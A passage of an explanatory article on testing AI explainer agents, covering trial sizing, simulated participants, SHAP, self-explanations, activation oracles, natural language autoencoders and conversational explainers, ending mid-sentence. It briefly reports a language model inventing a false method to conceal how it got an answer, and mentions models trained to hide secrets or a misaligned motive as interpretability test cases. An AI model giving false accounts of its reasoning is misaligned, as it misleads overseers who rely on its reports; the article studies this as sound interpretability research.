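The method makes follow rates easier to measure, but it distorts measured accuracy. If the invented bank ran its trial with half the recommendations wrong and its officers behaved as before, accuracy would fall from 62.5% without explanations to 55% with them. At the model's real accuracy of 80%, the same behaviour would raise accuracy by three points. Researchers can correct for this by putting the measured follow rates into the accuracy formula with the real value of *p*. The correction assumes that people accept advice at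 the same rates however often it is wrong, which is doubtful because people who see frequent errors may become more watchful. Researchers could test the assumption with a small additional group that sees errors at the normal rate.

### How many wrong recommendations a trial needs

Error-catching is hard to measure precisely because a good model makes few errors. Suppose researchers want to be able to detect a fall from 40% to 25%. They use the common 5% significance threshold and want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. A standard approximation gives the number of wrong recommendations needed in each arm:

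*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 149

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen threshold and power. Only wrong recommendations count towards the total of about 150, so each arm needs about 750 decisions if the model is right 80% of the time and about 3,000 if it is right 95% of the time.

Smaller effects need far larger trials. Detecting a fall from 40.0% to 37.7%, the difference in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, would take about 7,000 wrong recommendations per arm. That difference was not statistically significant, but the explanations could still have done harm, because the study's 95% confidence interval includes both a fall from 40.0% to roughly 32% and a rise to roughly 44%.

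The calculation also assumes that decisions are independent, but they aren't if each participant makes several, because some people accept recommendations more readily than others. Suppose each participant sees 20 recommendations, four of them wrong. If decisions were independent, 38 people per arm would be enough. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the usual correction multiplies the required number of wrong recommendations by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.6. Each arm then needs 240 wrong recommendations, or 60 people. The analysis must also allow for differences between people, as Guo and colleagues did in the house-price experiment.

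Adding participants doesn't make up for having too few cases. If everyone sees the same four errors, the trial measures how people handle those four, and other errors might be much easier or harder to catch. In the house-price experiment, each participant saw 12 houses from a pool of 733.

### AI models in place of participants

Because such trials are slow and expensive, some researchers have proposed using language models in place of human participants. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models on adapted versions of five human studies of explanations. They expected only that the models would rank the types of explanation in the same order as people did, not that their scores would match.

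One of the five studies was about reliance. The models classified cases from a census dataset with no advice, with advice and the important inputs marked, or with advice and two similar examples. All 14 models ranked these conditions in a way that correlated positively with the human ranking, although for six of them the uncertainty interval included values below zero. With three conditions, half of the possible orderings correlate positively with the human one, so this is an easy test to pass. Only four models reproduced the human order exactly, and nine swapped one neighbouring pair.

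In another, text-based version of the task, the models did so well without advice that there was little room for improvement, and the researchers left that version out of their main results. This problem is likely to grow as models improve. A model standing in for a person can't show how someone who needs help will respond to a bad explanation if the model itself rarely needs help.

Ranking conditions by average accuracy, as Kenny and colleagues did in the reliance study, can also hide a drop in error-catching. At the invented bank, the explanations would rank above the plain prediction even though they cut error-catching from 40% to 15%. The bank would not learn of this drop even from a stand-in that always reproduced the human ranking. Researchers could compare how often models and people follow wrong recommendations, but they would need human data on the same errors.

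Simulated participants also tend to show effects where people show none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model. If 20 out of 100 explanation designs really worked and both upper figures applied, the simulation would approve about 16 of the designs that work and 66 of those that don't. About a fifth of the approved designs would work, which is no better than picking designs at random.

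Hullman and colleagues still consider simulations useful for exploratory work, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing which designs to test on people. Kenny and colleagues present their method as a supplement to user testing, not a replacement.

For firmer conclusions, Hullman and colleagues favour statistical calibration, which combines a human sample with a larger simulated one. In a simple form, researchers give the same cases to people and to a language model, then use the difference between their results to correct the larger simulation. If people catch 30% of the errors and the model catches 50%, the simulation is 20 points too high. If the model then catches 46% in a much larger set of cases, the corrected estimate for people is 26%. The human participants must be representative of the people who will use the system, and the method saves money only if the model's answers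 closely match people's from case to case, which researchers can't know until they have tested some people.

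## What an explainer can know about the system it explains

A trial can show that an explainer agent led people to accept wrong recommendations, but not whether the explainer could have done better. That depends on what information the explainer had about the advising model. It may have seen only the case and the recommendation, or it may also have received a feature attribution, the advising model's stated reasons, or the numbers the model computed on the way to its answer. Each of these additional sources introduces its own errors, so an explainer with deeper access isn't always more accurate.

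### Inputs and outputs only

An explainer agent that receives only a loan application and the result "not credit-worthy" has to guess the reasons. It can write a sensible paragraph about low income, but nothing in its input would reveal that the advising model had relied on the postcode.

An explainer can test a guess if it can rerun the advising model on an edited case. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automate this for language models. Their system collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, then an investigating model picks out unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing a random-number function, and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the investigator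 renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

Such an investigation costs about $1 to $2, though rerunning a simple credit model would cost far less. It shows which edits change the output but not how the model computes it. An edit can also change several things at once, and some outputs shift for no apparent reason, as when a small prompt change renames a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. Karvonen and colleagues filter out such cases. They also treat only the measured effect of each edit as ground truth, because many of the investigator's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

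### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives the explainer measurements to work from. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the inputs to one prediction, and the winnings are the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. The share of input *i* is

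φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *n* is the number of inputs and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S have this applicant's values. The second bracket is therefore the change that input *i* makes when it joins the set, and the first bracket weights these changes so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally.

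With two inputs there are only two orders, so each share is the average of two changes. Take an invented model that predicts an average default risk of 20%. Given only this applicant's short credit history it predicts 35%, given only the low income 25%, and given both 60%. The shares are

credit history: ½ × (35 − 20) + ½ × (60 − 25) = 25 points

low income: ½ × (25 − 20) + ½ × (60 − 35) = 15 points

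They add up to 40 points, the gap between 20% and 60%. An explainer that receives these numbers can correctly write that credit history mattered more.

An explanation can report SHAP values accurately and still mislead people about what to change, because the values don't show how the inputs interact. In this example, the short history alone adds 15 points and the low income alone adds 5, but together they add 40. Shapley's rule splits the extra 20 points equally, so the low income is credited with 15. An applicant who reads that figure might expect a typical income to cut the risk to 45%, but replacing the low income with other applicants' incomes would cut it to 35% on average.

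Related inputs cause another problem. To calculate v(S), SHAP software usually fills in the missing inputs with values from other people, which can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model's output for such a person may be meaningless. The software can instead use only values that are realistic given the known inputs, but this can give credit to an input the model ignores. Suppose a model uses only postcode, and each income in the data occurs in only one postcode. Knowing the income then reveals the postcode, so v is the same for income alone, postcode alone and both together. Each input therefore gets half the credit, and an officer would see income as a reason for the refusal although the model never used it.

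SHAP values also depend on the comparison group. The same income can push the risk down relative to all applicants but up relative to approved ones, so an explanation that omits the group is ambiguous. Exact calculation is often impractical because the number of sets of inputs doubles with each input and passes a million at 20 inputs. For many models, the software therefore estimates the values from a sample, and the estimates can vary between runs. Even exact values describe how the model behaves and don't show whether it is right.

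### The advising model's own stated reasons

When the advising model is a language model, people can ask it for its reasons. It may write out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought) or justify the answer afterwards. Neither is sure to be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, give an example of a false self-explanation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, for large prime numbers such as the 9,973rd, which it could not produce unaided. When they put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut", the model answered correctly. Asked whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever mathematical method. The "top-secret" label may have encouraged it to conceal the source, but a person who trusted the reply would have been wrong about how it got the answer.

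Researchers usually can't observe a model's true reasons, so many test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's other answers. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied this test to GPT-4 and other models and found that their explanations often created false expectations, and that more plausible explanations were no better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which a second model predicts the answers with and without the explanation, and only the improvement counts. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) suggests that larger models explain themselves better.

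*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanations help people predict its answers. The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how it would answer a changed version of the question, first without its explanation and then with it. With the explanation, accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

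The gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, although some of it may come from seeing the same question twice. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when the new version of the question added background facts, but only from 36% to 40% when it reversed an assumption in the original, still below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

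Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule GPT-4 also applied to the new question, and misled when they included a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. For example, one participant read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

When language models took the participants' role, they gained far more from explanations than people did, though they saw a broader set of explanations. A weaker model gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Tests that use only models as readers may therefore overstate how much a self-explanation helps people.

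### Descriptions of single neurons

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Activations may contain information missing from the model's stated reasons, but people can't read them directly.

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. They showed GPT-4 passages marked with how strongly a neuron responded to each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. To score the description, they had GPT-4 use it alone to predict the neuron's responses to text, then compared the predictions with the real responses. Most descriptions scored poorly, and just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

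Even a good description of a neuron does little to explain why a model gave a particular answer, because each answer involves many neurons. Researchers have since trained models to interpret the activations behind an answer as a whole.

### Activation oracles and concept decoders

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert the activations into the oracle's processing at placeholder positions in the question, so that it handles them much like words. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues' *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracle is a copy of the model it reads, with further training. That training included about a million examples of tasks such as answering questions about a model's hidden instructions and predicting nearby text.

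The researchers tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets, because the right answers are known for those models. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word in only 21% of attempts, though the best earlier method of reading internals did so in 4%. The oracle was not trained to express uncertainty, so it often gives an answer even when it has little evidence.

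A correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle has found anything hidden. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case its answer reveals no more than reading the prompt would. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that a concept can be present in the activations even if the oracle can't put it into words.

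The *predictive concept decoder* of Huang and colleagues makes answers easier to check. Its encoder reduces the activations at each token to 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and its decoder answers questions from those concepts alone. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the question can't influence which concepts it selects, and a person can inspect the concepts behind any answer. The researchers label the concepts automatically and score the labels much as Bills and colleagues did.

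When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 refusals, one of the most active concepts had a label that referred to legal contexts. The same label also covered full stops and references to future events, so the finding only modestly supports the decoder's answer and doesn't show that legal risk caused the refusals.

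Another case has stronger support. Llama often ranks 9.11 as larger than 9.9, and the decoder linked this error to dates about 30% of the time. Researchers had already found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error.

The decoder also revealed the secret hint about prime numbers far more often than Llama itself did. However, it did best without the 16-concept limit, the feature that lets people check its answers.

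### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together at the AI company Anthropic. The *verbaliser* turns one activation into a few short paragraphs, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which they measure as

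share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The Anthropic systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Because no one asks the verbaliser a question, its output can include things investigators hadn't thought of. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian as the user's real first language well before the model wrote any Russian. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

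The verbaliser in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is rewarded for reconstruction, not truth, and it often produces false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, it might name a source that the text doesn't mention. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text were correct 64% of the time when they concerned its theme, 28% when they named a person, place or other entity, and 24% when they gave a specific detail.

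That article also describes an experiment showing that a good reconstruction score is no evidence that a description is true. NLA training normally begins with examples that Claude writes about each text, but the experimenters told Claude to write false ones. The resulting NLA scored 0.68 for reconstruction, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normally trained one, although 99.3% of its claims were false. The model was small, and even the normally trained NLA was accurate only 7.6% of the time, so the exact figures may not apply to larger systems.

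*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly finds that descriptions identify an activation reliably but give little help in spotting a false statement about it. A scoring model ranked the true description of an activation above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the other description was a fluent one of the same activation that contained one, two or four false claims, the model ranked the true one higher only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

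Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for themes and to trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring tokens. They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased in other models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen limits that increase with an alternative training method that accounts for the whole range of activations a description could fit.

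Rewarding an explainer directly for accuracy can make its descriptions less specific. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made claims more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a university's Korean language event, the ordinary natural language autoencoder wrongly named other universities, while the one trained for accuracy throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement" that probably involved a university.

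All these accuracy figures concern claims that researchers can check against the text. There is no such text for NLA descriptions in which a model suspects it is being tested or plans to deceive, so researchers at Anthropic look for supporting evidence instead. For example, they change the prompt and see whether the descriptions change as expected.

### Whether reading activations helps to predict behaviour

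Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these tools would help someone overseeing a model who can already read the prompt and the answer. Using the edited prompts from *Would this change your answer?*, they had Claude Opus 4.8 read an exchange and predict whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. In some conditions, Claude could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a *sparse autoencoder*, an older tool that breaks activations down into labelled features. None of the three improved its predictions, and the result was the same with models from OpenAI and Google as predictors.

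The tools influenced individual predictions, but outputs that were misleading or left out what mattered offset the helpful ones. The tools typically described the content of the edit and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. When an edit did change behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the claims tested.

These tools have done better on models that researchers trained to hide something. For example, AI agents were better at finding a deliberately misaligned model's hidden motive when they had an NLA, even without access to the model's training data. Such a secret may not appear anywhere in the text, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake often does.

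How much the tools help also depends on the reader. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to judge things like the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the essay alone, so the descriptions had less to add.

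### Explaining oneself or another model

A model might be able to explain itself better than other models can because it already has the machinery that produced its answer. Researchers call this *privileged access*. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) tested it by training different models to explain the same model.

In one task, the explainer had to predict what would happen when the researchers replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations with those from another prompt. In the other, it had to predict the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question. A prediction counted as correct only if it gave both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

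| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Correct after activations replaced | Correct after hint removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with training | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

After training, Qwen explained itself better than Llama explained Qwen. Without training, Qwen did very badly, and it predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time. These results give no reason to trust an ordinary chatbot's account of itself. The trained explainer also isn't quite the model it explains, because training changes the explainer while the original stays fixed.

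The advantage may come from similarity rather than self-knowledge. When Li and colleagues had models describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B, the slightly older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B itself (76.2). Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers trained a component to convert one model's activations into the other's format. An organisation that wants a separate explainer for a model's internals might therefore do better with a close relative of that model than with a more powerful but unrelated one.

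Other evidence suggests that the advantage doesn't extend to every kind of explanation. After training on the prompt-editing experiments described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B each predicted how edits would change the other's behaviour as accurately as the other model did. Both may simply have learned how such models tend to behave. It is unclear why Li and colleagues, using nearly the same pair of models, did find an advantage in predicting the effect of a hint.

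### Agentic interpretability

Most of these methods treat the advising model as an object to inspect. Been Kim and colleagues proposed a more cooperative approach in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). In "agentic interpretability", the model explains itself in conversation and adapts its explanations to what it infers the person already understands. The aim is to give the person a more accurate picture of how the model works, including concepts it uses that people don't yet have.

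A loan officer might tell an explainer model that income seems to be the deciding factor. The model could reply with two applicants who have the same income but different results, and ask the officer to predict the result for a third. A SHAP chart can't respond to a misunderstanding this way.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the approach gives up some completeness for interaction and is less suitable for high-stakes safety work where the model might be deceptive. A deceptive model could use what it learns about the person to make a false account more convincing. Even an honest model may be unable to report its own computation accurately, and conversation alone doesn't give it that ability. In the loan example, the pair of applicants is useful mainly because the officer can run both through the model and check the results.

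The approach is also hard to evaluate. Each officer's replies shape the explanation, so researchers can't score one fixed text or replay one officer's conversation with another. They could instead test each officer on new cases afterwards and compare the results with those of officers who had spent the same time studying the model's past decisions.

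## Turning technical explanations into prose and conversation

Most explainer agents that researchers have tested do something simpler than the adaptive teaching that Kim and colleagues propose. They put the output of a technical tool such as SHAP into words, either as a finished paragraph or as answers to a person's questions. In the systems described here, the explainer is a language model separate from the advising model. It can misreport the tool's output, and even an accurate report can leave people worse at spotting a wrong recommendation.

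### Checking a narrative against its table

Language models make copying errors when they turn a SHAP table into prose in one attempt. He and Martens built a loop that finds and corrects such errors automatically. Their advising model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and the loop works as follows:

1. A *narrator* receives the prediction and a table with one row per input. Each row gives the input's SHAP value, its value in this case, its average across all cases and a short description. The narrator writes a paragraph about the four inputs with the largest SHAP values.
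2. An *evaluator*, also a language model, reads the paragraph and lists what it implies about each input: its rank in importance, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and its value.
3. A simple program compares this list with the table and reports mismatches. The report names the input and the type of error but doesn't give the correct answer.
4. In some versions, a *critic* looks up the correct answer and tells the narrator what to change, for example to describe an influence as negative instead of positive.
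5. The narrator revises the paragraph, and the process repeats until no mismatch remains or the loop reaches its limit, which was two revisions in the main experiments.

The researchers calculate accuracy separately for ranks, signs and values, each time with the same formula:

accuracy = (1 ÷ (*M* × *n*)) × Σ_i Σ_j m_ij

Here *M* is the number of narratives and *n* is the number of inputs each covers. The term m_ij is 1 if the evaluator's entry for input *j* of narrative *i* matches the table, and 0 if it doesn't. If a narrative describes a value only loosely, as "many" or "often", the evaluator can leave the entry blank, which counts as correct.

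The faulty student narrative mentioned earlier shows how the scoring works. It gave the student's figure for going out as 5 instead of 4, presented weekend drinking as a positive influence instead of a negative one, and swapped the ranks of going out and past failures. The swap put both inputs in the wrong place, so two of the four ranks were right, an accuracy of 0.50. Three of the four signs and three of the four values were right, an accuracy of 0.75 for each.

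### How well the loop works

He and Martens tested the loop on 100 cases from five datasets, which covered exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. They compared five language models and five versions of the loop, starting every run from the same 100 narratives. A narrative counted as unfaithful if the evaluator found at least one mismatch with the SHAP table. In the best run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced the number of unfaithful narratives from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Rank accuracy rose from 0.905 to 0.990, sign accuracy from 0.958 to 1.000 and value accuracy from 0.990 to 0.998.

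The starting narratives were unusually poor. An older DeepSeek model had written four sets, and the researchers chose the worst to leave room for improvement. A system that starts from better drafts would have fewer errors to remove, so it would improve less.

The best run had no critic, but other models needed one. The table gives the number of unfaithful narratives left after two revisions, out of 100:

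| Version of the loop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 3 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 23 |
| Language-model critic | 9 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Rule-based critic | 8 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Language-model critic and coherence agent | 28 | 25 | 21 | 47 | 28 |
| Rule-based critic and coherence agent | 25 | 24 | 24 | 41 | 35 |

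Across the five models, 67 of 500 narratives remained unfaithful without a critic, compared with 42 with a rule-based critic. DeepSeek's results show why a critic can help. Of the 14 narratives it failed to correct without one, 10 failed because the feedback identified the type of error but not how to fix it. Claude and GPT-5 could apparently find the answer themselves, since the SHAP table was still in their instructions.

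The critic's precise instructions sometimes kept Claude from correcting its narratives. One narrative listed the four inputs in the right order but introduced the last with "most critically", so the evaluator read it as the second most important. The critic told the narrator to reorder the sentences, which were already in order, and change nothing else, so the misleading phrase stayed. Without a critic, Claude could reword such passages, and it sometimes replaced vague terms like "slightly" and "minor" with "the second most impactful factor".

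Vague wording also led the evaluator to report errors in narratives that were arguably correct. He and Martens tried to reduce these false alarms by having all five language models read each narrative and taking a majority vote. This helped most of the models, and Claude's best result improved from 3 unfaithful narratives to 1. DeepSeek, which interpreted difficult passages best, usually did worse when the four weaker models could outvote it. In Claude's runs, 18 false alarms remained after the vote. All five models had misread the text in 4 of them, and loan officers might well misread such passages too.

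The researchers checked for false alarms but not for errors that the evaluator had missed. For those, they relied on an earlier validation study in which a similar evaluator missed none. However, in each original run the same language model wrote the narratives and read them back, so it could in principle misread a sentence the same way it had miswritten it. The true number of errors could be higher than three.

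### When smoother prose is less faithful

The loop did worst when it included a *coherence agent*, a language model that suggests ways to make the text flow better. Many of its suggestions were harmless, such as replacing "However" with "In addition" between two points on the same side. Others changed the narrative's description of the model.

In one credit case, the narrative listed a point in the applicant's favour (the current account), then one against (other instalment plans), then another in favour (length of employment). The coherence agent recommended grouping the favourable points. That makes the paragraph easier to read, but readers usually take the order of the points as their order of importance. If the instalment plans ranked second and employment third, the new order swaps them. Some suggestions went further and reversed the direction of an influence to match common sense.

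Claude's rank accuracy fell from 0.905 to 0.860 with the coherence agent and a language-model critic, and Mistral's fell from 0.897 to 0.748. These versions of the loop also kept revising narratives that were already faithful, which gave the coherence agent more chances to introduce errors. To judge the gain in readability, He and Martens relied only on their own reading of a sample, and they leave how to coordinate the two kinds of feedback to later work.

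Even without a coherence agent, the narrator could change an explanation to fit common sense. In one student's SHAP table, a lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the starting narrative described it as a disadvantage. An odd influence like this may be a sign that the prediction model has learned a spurious pattern, so the change made the explanation more plausible but hid a clue that the decision-maker could have used. The loop corrected most errors of this kind because the program compares the signs in the narrative with those in the table, whether or not they make sense.

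### What the accuracy scores leave out

A perfect score means only that the text agrees with the SHAP table, which He and Martens assume is faithful to the prediction model. If the table wrongly attributes the effect of postcode to income, a narrative that repeats this error scores 1.0 on all three measures, and the loop would revise a narrative without the error to match the table.

The scores also don't cover the reasons that the narrator adds. In a narrative about why a football team was unlikely to produce the man of the match, the narrator wrote that the team's 22 fouls lowered the chances, "likely reflecting poor discipline" that may have disrupted its play. The table included the number of fouls and the direction of their influence, but nothing about discipline. The evaluator listed such assumptions, but the accuracy formula doesn't use them. In a loan case, a narrator could correctly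 report that a short time in the current job counted against the applicant, then add that this suggests unreliability. That addition might influence the loan officer's decision without changing the score.

Covering more inputs makes the task harder. When the number doubled from four to eight, GPT-5's overall accuracy after two revisions fell from 0.989 to 0.940, while DeepSeek's barely changed. Even with a limit of ten rounds instead of three, most models improved quickly in the first two revisions and then levelled off.

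### Rice advice that got worse with revision

Revision can do harm when there is no table of right answers to check against. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model write advice for rice farmers and revise it ten times. They began with a random forest that predicted yields on 28 fields on a farm in Fukushima, Japan, from soil, weather and farming practices. Claude Sonnet 4 received a SHAP chart of the 20 most influential inputs and wrote a first set of recommendations (round 0). In each later round, it selected further charts to improve the advice, wrote code to produce them from the farm's data, and rewrote the advice using the results.

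Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including clarity, practicality and scientific credibility. Each received the versions in random order without knowing which round they came from. The average scores were:

| | Round 0 | Best round | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| AI judges | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

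The crop scientists scored the best version 33% higher than the first, and the AI judges scored it 30% higher. Later versions scored lower, and the crop scientists rated the final one well below the first.

The early improvement came largely from more specific advice. In round 0, the advice was to use shallow flooding in hot periods, with no depth given. In round 3, it was to keep 3 to 5 centimetres of water in cool periods, never less than 2, and to take protective measures if the daily maximum stayed below 22°C for more than five days. But the farm's data contained no variable for water depth, and the weather figures were averages over whole growth stages, so the depths and the five-day rule can't have come from the data. They may still be good advice, and the crop scientists gave round 3 its highest marks for scientific credibility, but they don't explain the yield model's predictions.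 A farmer couldn't tell which parts of the advice came from the farm's own records.

By round 10, the language model had produced 93 charts and added estimates of return on investment and simulations of financial risk, although the data included no costs or prices. Scores rose for considering costs but fell for conciseness. Yamaguchi and colleagues observe that the agent had no internal way to recognise that its economic reasoning was groundless.

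The difference from He and Martens's loop may come from the feedback. Their evaluator looks for specific errors and, in the versions without a coherence agent, the process stops when the evaluator finds none. The rice agent was asked in every round what else it could analyse, and it always found something.

The AI judges were too generous, scoring each criterion between 1.4 and 2.3 points higher than the crop scientists on average. They ranked the rounds in a broadly similar order, with rank correlations from 0.58 to 0.90, and the round they rated best was at most one away from the crop scientists' choice. But they rated the final version higher than the first, while the crop scientists rated it a full point lower. A developer with only the AI scores might have concluded that ten revisions were better than none.

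Individual AI judges also differed greatly in how closely they matched the crop scientists. The researchers compared the round each judge rated best with the round the scientists rated best, on each of the seven criteria and on the overall average. Gemini 3.0 Pro was within one round of the scientists on seven of these eight measures, while Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, was that close on only one. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore recommend testing several AI judges against expert scores in a pilot and excluding models related to the one that writes the explanations. The remaining judges would decide when to stop, and an expert would check the chosen version.

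The study followed a single series of revisions by one model on one farm, so round 3 is not a general stopping point. No farmer scored the advice or tried it, and it is unknown whether the version experts liked best would have produced more rice.

### Explainers that answer questions

Unlike a written paragraph, a conversational explainer can answer a reader's further questions. Early results from TalkToModel, published in 2023, were encouraging. According to He and colleagues, most participants in its evaluation preferred it to the alternative and performed better with it.

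*XAgent*, by Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, describes a 2024 system in which a person asks about a credit prediction and the software matches the question to the closest entry in a bank of standard questions. The software runs the explanation method linked to that entry, puts the result into a prewritten template and passes the text to Llama 2, a language model, with instructions to improve the wording without adding or omitting anything. If it can't match the question confidently, it offers the person five similar ones. If the question lacks a necessary detail, such as which input the person means, the software asks for it.

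This design limits what the language model can do, but errors can still enter at several points. The software may match a question to the wrong method and correctly answer a question the person didn't ask. Llama 2 may change the meaning while improving the style, and XAgent has no evaluator to compare the final text with the method's output. Llama 2 also answers questions about terminology, such as what "accuracy" means, from its own training. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it may invent things, but for these questions they prefer an inaccurate answer to none, to keep the conversation going. This would be a poor choice in a lending office, because an officer who misunderstands a term may misread every later answer that uses it.

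In newer agents, the language model interprets the question, chooses the tool and writes the answer without a template. People can phrase questions as they like and get a more natural reply, but the software places fewer limits on what the model can write.

### The loan experiment

He and colleagues tested whether conversation helps people decide when to follow an AI's advice. Their 306 participants, most of whom had no background in machine learning, each judged ten loan applications. For each one, they first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer. The AI was right in seven of the ten cases.

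Each participant was in one of five groups. The control group saw only the recommendation. A second group could also use a dashboard with five explanation tools, which showed how an input affects predictions in general, the SHAP values for the case, the smallest change that would reverse the result, the prediction for an edited application, and the steps of a decision tree. A third group used the same tools through a chat window with ready-made questions. A fourth had a similar chat that also directed them to the three inputs they had called most important in their first decision, so that they would compare their reasons with the AI's. The fifth could type any question to an agent based on GPT-4, which chose a tool and explained the result.

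| Condition | People | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Relative self-reliance | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only (control) | 61 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 61 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Chat with ready-made questions | 62 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 52 |
| Chat directed at people's own reasons | 61 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 45 |
| Language-model agent | 61 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 62 |

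People with the language-model agent took almost three times as long as the control group and were about equally accurate. They agreed with the AI much more often. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer only 11% of the time (their relative self-reliance), compared with 57% in the control group. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and every group was less accurate than the 70% they would have reached by always following the AI.

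The published averages are enough to estimate how often people caught the AI's errors. With two possible answers, agreement includes the wrong recommendations that people accepted, and accuracy includes those they rejected. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

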